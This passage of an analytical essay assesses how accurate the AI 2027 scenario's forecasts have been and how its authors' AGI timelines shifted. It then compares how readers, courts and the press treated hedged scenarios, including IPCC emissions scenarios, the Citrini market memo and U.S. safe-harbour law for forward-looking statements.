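The average also depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors averaged within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent, because they think computing power is a less central measure of progress. Choosing the method that lowered their grade is some reason to trust their motives, but the same facts could have produced any grade from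 58 to 84 percent.

They also went through the story's descriptions and judged most to be on pace. Some were easy to get right. They admit, for example, that a passage on how companies train a model to follow a written set of rules was already true when they published it.

The hardest number to grade was "uplift", how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and reported that uplift was only 17 percent of what the authors had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025, when the story begins. Kokotajlo thought it had grown about as fast as they expected, from a lower start. But he treats 17 percent as the score, while Lifland says that progress was 17 percent slower than predicted, which would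 make the score 83 percent. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so either figure would be an educated guess.

### The August 2026 update

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Part of the increase from its earlier estimate was probably real, since AI companies' revenue had risen further above the scenario's figures and their valuations had nearly reached them. But the team had also changed what it measured. It removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025. It left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data, and it began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for those used inside companies.

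As a result, the failed benchmark forecast no longer lowers the average. Removing it is reasonable when measuring how fast AI is progressing now, but the forecast belongs in any assessment of how reliable the authors are.

The authors say their biggest error was about public attention to AI. They expected concern about AI to grow in a particular opinion survey, and it hasn't. They wonder whether they picked the wrong measure, since AI seems to get much more attention than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecast is very hard to prove wrong if its authors can choose a better measure after missing on the first one.

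The forecast about China was the other clear miss. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and concentrates on acquiring computing power. The authors say they aren't experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened. The story was closer on how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, which it put at about six months. The authors cite an estimate of seven.

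This miss will make the theft forecast harder to grade, because the forecast is conditional and one of the events it depends on has not happened. If February 2027 passes without a theft, the authors can fairly say that the conditions were never met. By the same reasoning, they should claim only limited credit if a theft does happen.

### What outside graders found

Outsiders have often judged *AI 2027* more favorably than its authors have. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that reality was only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by an independent AI consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or could not be tested yet. The first group makes up 51 percent of all the predictions, or 87 percent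 of the 31 with a clear verdict.

The tracker found that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, while those about its dangers were coming true early. Its main example of an early danger is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. The tracker compares this model with Agent-2, which the story places in early 2027, and concludes that reality was about a year ahead.

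FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same model, Mythos, to a different sentence in the story. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff contributed to the original timelines forecast. Its update quotes a remark from the chapter on late 2025 that Agent-1 is a good hacker because of its training in coding. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late. Both matches are defensible, so a grader could choose one to make reality look fast or the other to make it look slow.

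FutureSearch also draws looser parallels. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to cross certain lines in its work for the Pentagon. Both involve the government and AI safety, but the story is about individual employees, while the real case concerned a whole company, which a federal judge then protected. FutureSearch says a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, but it found the similarities unnerving enough to move its median forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers from 2032 to 2031.

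Correct predictions are also weaker evidence if people with other views would have made the same ones. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion of progress and people who expect a slower, messier course do not disagree much about what happens before AGI. Lifland objected that there will be evidence for one side or the other before then, though he agreed that it may not be obvious. Suppose the first group gave an event an 80 percent chance and the second gave it 70. If it happens, a reader should multiply her odds in favour of the first group by only 1.14 (0.8 ÷ 0.7), and five such events would not quite double them.

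### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In 2025 a critic writing as titotal examined the model that *AI 2027* published to support its dates. The model relies heavily on time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the programming tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them.

These horizons have been doubling at a fairly regular rate. In part of the model, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, then infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite after five years whether AI starts with tasks that take a minute or a week.

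titotal argued that there was no evidence for a curve of this shape and that the choice of formula was arbitrary. The authors had also used their own judgement in places where they could have followed a curve fitted to the data. Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the choice of formula was fairly arbitrary, but he thought there were good arguments that progress might accelerate, and he had given this a 45 percent chance in the original model. He defended adjusting the numbers by judgement and modelling important effects for which nobody has data. He also thought the model was the least bad one available.

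He conceded that a graph the team had shared on social media did not show a typical run of its model, and that the team had failed to explain that even its "exponential" case speeds up once AI begins to help with research. He also agreed that one argument for acceleration was weak and removed it. He paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, but maintained that AI could plausibly surpass the best human programmers by 2027.

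The bad graph affected the grading too. In February 2026, the authors found that time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run in which such an AI arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line they had originally drawn. A reader relying on the graph would have thought progress was a third slower than forecast, when it matched the model almost exactly.

Lifland also considered adding a disclaimer that the model depended on intuitive guesses. He hesitated because people outside his circle might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he acknowledged that this could be motivated reasoning. The risk of dismissal is a poor reason to leave out a disclaimer, because readers need to know whether the dates depend on guesses to decide how far to trust them.

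In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The AI Futures Project then replaced that model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. So titotal was right that the original model was fragile, but its dates could still be right, and the team has since moved part of the way back towards them.

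### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) after several newspapers confused medians with modal years. The piece gives a dated history of both men's median forecasts for AGI. The April 2026 figures below come from subtracting the year-and-a-half reduction that the team reported in its next update.

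| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

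AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates moved earlier again. New models had continued a fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he now thought AI would need a horizon of one year, rather than three, to automate coding. This second change was a matter of judgement, and at four months per doubling it alone would bring the date forward by about six months, since tripling takes about 1.6 doublings.

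In August 2026, the team reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now November 2028, and the year he thought most likely had moved from 2027 to 2028. If so, his median was almost back to where it had been when *AI 2027* came out.

Forecasters are supposed to revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, so the revisions alone do not count against the authors. They do show that no single date is very reliable. A reader who adopted Lifland's median in November 2025 would have had to move it by about a year and a half within five months.

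For the August update, the team also estimated the date of automated coding in two new ways, from uplift in coding and from AI companies' revenue. The results were close to those from time horizons, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But he had supplied his own guesses for all three methods, so the estimates were not fully independent. The authors accept that they may have been unconsciously biased, though they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers.

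In a simple version of the uplift method, the forecast date depends heavily on those guesses. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that this gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that companies would rather lose their programmers than their AI once it makes the work 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If AI now makes programmers only 4 percent faster, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest believable figure, the gain needs 8.9 doublings and the date becomes spring 2030.

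### What the dates had been dates of

The August update also specified that the forecasts are now conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government stepping in to slow it down. The team admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents had implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the team "hadn't thought much about this", and some members had explicitly assumed that there would be none. As late as January 2026, it had described its overall forecasts as being about "what will happen in the world".

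A forecast of when AGI would arrive if nothing held it back differs from a forecast of when it will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nothing holds it back, and a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent that. The reader should then put the chance of AGI by that date at 35 percent (0.7 × 0.5). Even if she trusts the forecaster completely, she would be 15 percentage points too confident if she treated the forecaster's median as a prediction about the world.

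The confusion also makes the past dates harder to compare. If Kokotajlo and Lifland were making different assumptions about slowdowns, some of the gap between their medians may not have been a disagreement about AI. The forecasts are harder to grade, too. If governments slow AI down, as the team now recommends, and AGI has not arrived by 2030, someone will have to judge whether it would have arrived without the slowdown.

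### How other forecasters did

How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on which forecasts it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project to review a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Because the AI Futures Project was involved, the review is not a fully independent check. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

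| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

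Like *AI 2027*, they overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. Their worst underestimate was of revenue, which *AI 2027* predicted much more accurately. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on AI's real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from is scarcer.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in forecasting benchmarks as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. So accurately forecasting next year's benchmarks is weak evidence that someone is right about AGI, which is what most readers of a scenario want to know.

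Expertise or a strong record on other subjects has not guaranteed accurate forecasts either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and forecasters with excellent records answered questions about AI and other dangers. Both groups gave AI less than a 10 percent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025, though the specialists were less wrong than the forecasters.

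Few authors publish their misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It chose claims that could clearly fail within twelve months, and 48 percent of them were fully right. This figure is not directly comparable with the 51 percent in the *AI 2027* tracker, which counts predictions that are merely on track.

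The same result can count as a hit or a miss depending on the forecast. By spring 2026, AI companies were earning more than *AI 2027* had predicted. But *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, graded the same revenue as a disappointment because Aschenbrenner had sketched about $100 billion a year.

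## How readers took three hedged scenarios

Experiments can show how a few hundred volunteers respond to a label, but not what happens when a scenario reaches journalists, investors and politicians, who often have their own uses for it. Such people have read scenarios about the climate, the American economy and AI, and some ignored the authors' disclaimers about how to take the text. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because the news rarely covers readers who understood a disclaimer.

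### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios came from six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* said that no scenario was the most likely and gave none a probability. It picked six to illustrate the range and called them all "equally sound". This presumably meant that each was well made, but readers could easily take it to mean "equally likely".

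In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100, without saying how likely different outcomes in that range were. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in Nature that readers would supply the probabilities themselves. A government that considers 5.8°C a remote possibility will plan very differently from one that considers it as likely as 3°C. Schneider thought experts, despite their doubts, could estimate the odds better than the officials who would otherwise have to guess.

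Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in the same journal, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Both had worked on the scenarios, so they were defending their own decision.

Later that month, two climate modellers did what Schneider had predicted. They needed probabilities to estimate future warming, and the panel had provided none, so they assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They said so openly and had no obvious political motive. But equal weights make each outcome's probability depend on how many scenarios of each kind someone happened to write. If 10 of 40 scenarios have very high emissions, equal weights give that outcome a 25 percent chance. If someone adds 10 more versions of the same high-emissions story, the chance rises to 40 percent (20 of 50),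 although nothing in the world has changed.

The dispute continued as the panel planned its next assessment. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) summarise the argument that good decisions need probabilities, and that decision-makers who don't get them from experts will make their own politically motivated estimates. They reply that publishing experts' probabilities doesn't keep politics out, because decision-makers find those that fit their own values and policies the most credible. They also warn that writing a probability down makes people treat it as more solid than it is. Past trends may be a poor guide to future emissions, since the twenty-first century could differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

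They suggest that analysts start with policies instead of futures. The analysts simulate thousands of futures, pick out the ones in which a policy does badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against those. They then ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for a different policy to be better. The AI company that could prevent a $5 billion theft for $200 million could reason this way, since its managers only have to decide whether the chance of a theft is above 4 percent, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

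Lempert and colleagues admit that this method relies on judgement too, since someone has to choose the models and the policies. It suits planners who have policies to compare and analysts to test them. A newspaper reader who wants to know how hot the world will get has neither. Schneider's objection seems right in her case, because she will form some estimate whether or not the experts offer one.

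### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

Researchers later developed a new set of climate scenarios, including one with very high emissions called RCP8.5. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and popular writers widely described this scenario as "business as usual", although its developers had designed it as a high-emissions scenario.

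"Business as usual" can mean a future in which governments adopt no further climate policies, and RCP8.5 was one of the higher possibilities for such a future. It can also mean where the world is heading. If a study says that a city will flood "under business as usual", most people will take that as a forecast. Specialists as well as journalists used the new label, which implied a likelihood that the scenario's developers had not claimed.

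Climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature in 2020 that the label was misleading. They pointed out that coal use would have to grow about fivefold by the end of the century for emissions to rise as high as in RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

Others defended the scenario that August. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions (2020)* reports that total past emissions were within 1 percent of those in RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. This is a good reason to use RCP8.5 to study risks over the next few decades. It is a weaker reason to use it for 2100, because scenarios that start in the same year take time to diverge, and emissions could match RCP8.5 closely until mid-century and then differ greatly. The defenders maintained that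 emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 were still "highly plausible" in 2100. So specialists disagreed about whether the scenario was plausible, as well as about what to call it.

### The newest climate scenarios

The scenarios that will inform the panel's next assessment no longer include these very high emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cite trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions.

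They still don't give probabilities, because they think estimating them takes subjective judgements that researchers in the field don't widely share. But they tell readers more than the panel did in 2000. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. They also designed the highest scenario to be "as high as plausible", and expect people to consider it less likely than those in the middle of the range. Giving all the scenarios equal weight would now go against that expectation. "Non-negligible" is still vague, though, because a planner can't tell whether it means 1 percent or 10.

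All the scenarios also leave out the effects of climate change on society, so that other researchers can work those out separately. Readers could easily miss this. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the omission matters most for the high scenarios, where the effects would be largest. Someone who took the highest scenario as a complete picture of 2100 would be imagining a much hotter world whose economy had not been harmed by the heat.

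Scenarios can also go out of date before most people see them. Researchers began producing the data for the previous set in 2015 and finished the main climate simulations in 2020. By then, several years that were still in the future in the scenarios had already passed. Studies of effects, such as those on farming or health, came even later. The date in *AI 2027* had a similar problem, since the group chose it more than a year before publication.

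Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Donald Trump responded to the change on 17 May with "GOOD RIDDANCE". According to *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, he wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that "its own projections" were wrong.

Trump was blaming the panel for a failed forecast. The panel had used the scenario in its assessments, but outside modelling groups had developed it, and they had not said it would happen. It also isn't clear that anyone was wrong. A scenario can be plausible when researchers write it and implausible fifteen years later, particularly if governments adopt policies to prevent it. But critics already thought RCP8.5 unlikely in 2020. And climate scientists share the blame with the President for treating the scenario as a projection, because many of them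 had called it business as usual.

IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a short explainer from a consortium of modelling teams, notes that the new high scenario could still bring more than 4°C of warming by 2100. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude from his post that the danger had passed.

### A memo from June 2028

The climate panel's warning was easy to miss, because most people never open a report on emissions scenarios. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, put its warning at the top of a blog post, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on Sunday 22 February 2026. Citrini wrote the post after working through the idea with Alap Shah, a friend of the firm. In the introduction, it wrote, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." It added that it was modelling a possibility that others had relatively neglected, and hoped to leave readers better prepared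 for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes.

That disclaimer is fairly informative. If the authors chose the subject because few people had explored it, publishing the scenario is little evidence that they thought it likely. Unlike the *AI 2027* team, they also didn't call their scenario their best guess.

The rest of the post is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent, and unemployment has reached 10.2 percent (Fortune, 2026). *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a newsletter by Linas that is critical of the memo, describes how this happens in the scenario. Companies replace office workers with AI agents, and those workers stop spending. Businesses that depend on consumers then suffer, and defaults on private loans spread losses to the insurers that hold the loans. The memo calls this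 a spiral with no natural brake.

The figures look like official statistics. A forecaster who thought unemployment might rise sharply would probably write "around 10 percent", but a memo supposedly written in 2028 would give the figure to one decimal place. The decimal makes the memo more convincing as a story but doesn't indicate how sure Citrini Research was.

Readers disagreed about what sort of text the memo was. The memo stated that it was not "AI doomer fan-fiction", but Fortune called it "financial fiction". The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." A bearish investor expects prices to fall, so Burry was treating the memo, perhaps jokingly, as its authors' opinion of the market.

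### Whether the memo moved the market

Share prices fell on the Monday after the memo came out. Linas reports that IBM lost nearly 13 percent and the investment firm KKR 9 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that a piece of self-published fiction may have "partly caused" the week's dip, which would be a first.

The timing fits, and the memo reached many people. Linas puts its readership on X at 16 million, but X counts views, and far fewer people will have finished a long memo about private credit. KKR's fall also fits the story quite well, since the firm has large private credit and insurance businesses, and both industries suffer in the memo.

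IBM's fall is less convincing evidence because, on the same day, Anthropic promoted its Claude Code tool as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still rely on. Investors therefore had a reason to sell IBM shares even if they had never heard of Citrini Research. Bloomberg also points out that Wall Street had already been through several waves of selling over AI in the past year. The memo may have started the selling, added to it, or only given journalists a vivid explanation for it.

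Even if the memo caused some of the fall, that wouldn't show that investors mistook it for a prediction. Suppose an investor gave a 38 percent market crash a 2 percent chance before reading the memo and a 5 percent chance afterward. Her expected loss from such a crash would rise by about 1.1 percent of what she owns (0.03 × 38). She could reasonably want to pay about 1 percent less for shares while still thinking it 95 percent likely that no such crash will happen. If many investors made the same adjustment, prices would fall by about that much even though all of them had understood the disclaimer.

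Another investor might sell only because she expects other people to panic, without changing her mind about the economy. She would be right to sell if they did. A fall in prices shows that people wanted to sell, but not what they believed about 2028.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938. Welles presented a Martian invasion as if CBS were reporting it live. The programme included occasional reminders that it was a drama, but by Krugman's account thousands of Americans panicked, fled their homes and jammed telephone switchboards.

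The comparison is useful, but the two audiences could make different mistakes. Someone who tuned in late to the 1938 broadcast could miss the notice and think that Martians were landing in New Jersey. Readers in February 2026 could not mistake a memo dated June 2028 for news, but they could misjudge how likely its story was, and a reminder that the events were invented would not have corrected that.

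The panic of 1938 is also disputed. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few people heard the broadcast and that newspapers greatly exaggerated the reaction. If they are right, the most famous example of an audience missing a disclaimer is partly a journalistic exaggeration. Similar caution applies to stories about the Citrini memo, because a blog post crashing the market makes a better headline than shares falling for several reasons.

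### What the memo's critics were refuting

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a response within days. Fortune reports that Frank Flight, who wrote it, used current economic data to argue against the memo, and the magazine describes the response as a systematic debunking. Flight treated the memo as a claim about the real economy, despite the sentence at the top of the memo.

Citrini Research offered its memo as a risk worth preparing for. Current data can't refute a scenario about 2028, but they can show that the risk is smaller than it seems. If companies were adopting AI slowly and still hiring office workers in early 2026, a collapse by June 2028 would be harder to believe. The same data would be weaker evidence against a similar collapse in 2032.

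Linas objects mainly to the speed. The newsletter estimates that the memo's scenario requires the economy to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has, while everything that would normally slow a crisis fails at once. If there were five such checks, such as government spending and new businesses hiring displaced workers, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be about 0.24 percent (0.3⁵).

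A defender of the memo would deny that the brakes are independent. If AI improved fast enough to replace office workers within two years, it might also do the jobs at the new businesses and leave governments too little time to respond. One cause could then disable several brakes together, and the chance would be much higher than a quarter of 1 percent. So the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, a forecasting question that calling the memo a scenario doesn't settle.

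Critics mostly faulted Citrini Research for getting the economy wrong, not for deceiving anyone. That seems fair, because the disclaimer was prominent. An investor who read it and sold everything would have little ground for complaint against Citrini. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the unemployment figure would have a better excuse for believing it, but whoever cut off the introduction would share the blame.

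Investors had another reason to look beyond the disclaimer. People who write about markets often own shares or have bet against them, and the words "a scenario, not a prediction" don't disclose those positions. Readers can judge whether the authors stood to gain from a fall in share prices only if the authors separately disclose their investments.

### A vice president reads AI 2027

*AI 2027* was presented as both its authors' best guess and one of many possible futures, so readers could take it in more than one way. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

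This is close to the choice between slowing down and racing that the committee faces in *AI 2027*. A politician can think about that choice without believing it will arrive in 2027, or at all. If *AI 2027* led Vance to consider the choice, he was using the scenario the way Shell's planners hoped their managers would use theirs. But we can't tell from the interview whether it did. American politicians were worrying about an AI race with China long before April 2025, and Vance may already have had his answer in mind when he read the story.

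The interview also doesn't show how likely Vance thinks the story's events are. Supporters of *AI 2027* sometimes mention that the Vice President has read it, which is evidence of its reach but hardly evidence that he believed it. Deferring to the scenario because he read it would be a further mistake, since he has no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

### How newspapers postponed the end of humanity

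In January 2026, shortly after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine Inc wrote that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

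Inc's headline is wrong even about the story, in which people die in 2030 and only in the race ending. The authors had revised their forecasts of when AI would reach certain abilities, such as fully automating coding, but had not postponed a date for human extinction. The headlines attached those forecast dates to the most frightening ending, which most of the authors did not confidently expect.

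The AI Futures Project replied with a list of the articles' errors. These included suggesting that its authors had been confident about 2027 and comparing the old modal year with a new median or with the new model's output. Such comparisons can make a forecast appear to slip even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. If her modal year was 2027 and her median was 2031, she could publish the first number in April and the second in January, and a journalist might report a four-year delay.

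Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than some of these comparisons imply. The table uses the dates he and Lifland published. Where they gave only a year, it uses the middle of that year, as the group does.

| What a journalist compares | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old median with his new median | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| The old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | Mid-2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
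| The old modal year with Lifland's new median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | About 7½ years |

Only the first row measures a change in one person's view. The last row mixes two people's estimates as well as two statistics, and a similar mix-up occurred in press coverage. The website for the new model originally displayed dates based on Lifland's estimates, and the AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented them as Kokotajlo's.

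The displayed dates were what the model produces when every input is set to its median value, not Lifland's median forecasts or the model's median results. The group warns that this output can differ significantly from the model's median result. For example, suppose a project has two stages, and each has a two-thirds chance of taking 1 year and a one-third chance of taking 10. The median for each stage is 1 year, so putting the medians into the model gives a total of 2 years. But both stages go quickly only 44 percent of the time (⅔ × ⅔), so the median total is 11 years. A journalist in a hurry would have been unlikely to notice this difference.

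### What the authors admitted

The group blamed the newspapers for "substantial errors" but accepted some responsibility. It called the comparison of old modes with new medians wrong but "tricky", because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It had explained on the model's website that the dates were based on Lifland's estimates, but it changed the display to use Kokotajlo's. It also acknowledged that people other than the journalists had found its changes hard to follow.

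These admissions were sensible. *AI 2027* took its title from a modal year, but its authors mostly discussed medians when they revised their forecasts. To compare the forecasts fairly, a journalist had to notice that the statistics differed and then find a matching pair. The group could have prevented much of the confusion by putting a small table of old and new medians at the top of its announcement. The journalists share the blame, since they could have asked Kokotajlo for his old median.

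A clearer disclaimer alone might not have prevented these errors. The group had added its note about the modal year to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025, about two months before these articles appeared. But the group listed only articles that got something wrong, so we can't tell from the list whether the note helped other journalists describe the forecast correctly.

One reader suggested that the group use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do, so that a word like "probable" always means roughly the same thing. This would improve on "plausible", but it would not have helped much in January, when the newspapers were confused about which numbers to compare, not about what the words meant.

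Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's commentary on *AI 2027* soon after it came out, predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast. He expected some unlikely event to slow AI down, and he expected readers who don't understand forecasts to count this against the authors. He saw no way to prevent that, but he thought it best to write down the prediction in advance, and wished *AI 2027* had done so more visibly than in a footnote.

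One of the authors replied that perhaps they should have made it clearer, but that more caveats might have hurt their credibility with many readers, and that the first footnote already seemed fairly prominent. The concern about credibility was reasonable, since many people take a caveat as a sign that the writer doesn't know much. Still, this means the authors knew they were choosing between seeming credible to some readers and being clear to others, and a reader who mistook 2027 for their median has some reason to resent that choice.

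Harms had predicted a reaction to slow progress, but he hadn't mentioned the statistical errors that newspapers also made. He was more careful than most readers, and discussed the difference between a mode and a median in his commentary. Yet he began it by telling people that the authors "predict a strong chance" that everyone would be effectively dead within six years. If an author gave superintelligence a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, and a 40 percent chance of then killing everyone, the combined chance would be 24 percent. Harms could fairly call that enormous risk a strong chance, but many readers would take the phrase to mean more than 50 percent.

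## How the law treats cautious forecasts and fiction disclaimers

Judges regularly decide whether a warning in a document excuses the rest of it. In the United States, investors sue companies over forecasts that proved wrong, and people who recognise themselves in novels sue the novelists. These cases show which hedges have protected writers and which haven't, though nobody wrote the legal rules with AI scenarios in mind.

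### When a warning protects a forecast

American courts developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which an investor can't win a claim that a forecast misled her if the same document contained warnings good enough to correct the impression it gave. A well-known example involved the Taj Mahal, an Atlantic City casino that Donald Trump financed by selling $675 million of bonds. The prospectus said the partnership behind the casino believed it would earn enough to pay its debts. When the casino ran into trouble, bondholders sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1993 because the prospectus had warned that the casino had no operating history and faced strong competition. The court added that warnings must be substantive and tailored to the forecast, so a blanket warning that investments are risky would usually not be enough.

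Warnings also don't protect a speaker who knows the danger is much worse than they suggest. Milton Pollack, a federal judge in New York, compared such a person to a hiker who tells his companion to watch for a ditch while knowing the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

Congress passed a similar rule in 1995, now *15 U.S.C. § 78u–5*. Lawyers call it a safe harbour because it protects companies from private lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", such as revenue projections. A company is protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the results differ. Without such warnings, the company is still protected unless the person suing proves that whoever made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading.

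FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes two 1999 appeals decisions that show both kinds of protection. In one, shareholders lost because they had not specifically alleged that a company's spokesperson knew the forecasts were false. In the other, the safe harbor protected a company's press releases because they contained sufficient warnings.

Suppose a carmaker predicts that it will sell 100,000 electric cars next year. Investors could estimate how likely the forecast is to fail if the company added that its only battery supplier is on strike, but they would learn nothing new from "actual results may differ". Scenario authors face the same choice between a disclaimer about the whole scenario and a note about a particular weak point.

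It is less clear whether a company must have named the risk that later materialised. In *Asher v. Baxter*, a 2004 appeals case, the court let shareholders seek evidence about whether the warnings were adequate, unless those warnings had named that risk. Some commentators feared the ruling would make companies less likely to publish forecasts. About two years later, a lawyer at the firm Paul, Weiss reported that fears of the safe harbour's demise had not come true.

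The safe harbour can protect dishonest forecasters too. Most courts treat good warnings and lack of knowledge as separate defences, either of which is enough, so a company with good warnings may be safe even if its executives knew that a forecast was false. Those executives would clearly be at fault on van Elswyk's account of hedging, since they signalled a belief they didn't have. Congress accepted that risk to encourage companies to publish forecasts.

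### Why an honest opinion can still mislead

Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing home residents, sold shares to the public using a document that said "we believe" its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from those manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued the company under a law that didn't require them to prove intent to deceive. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

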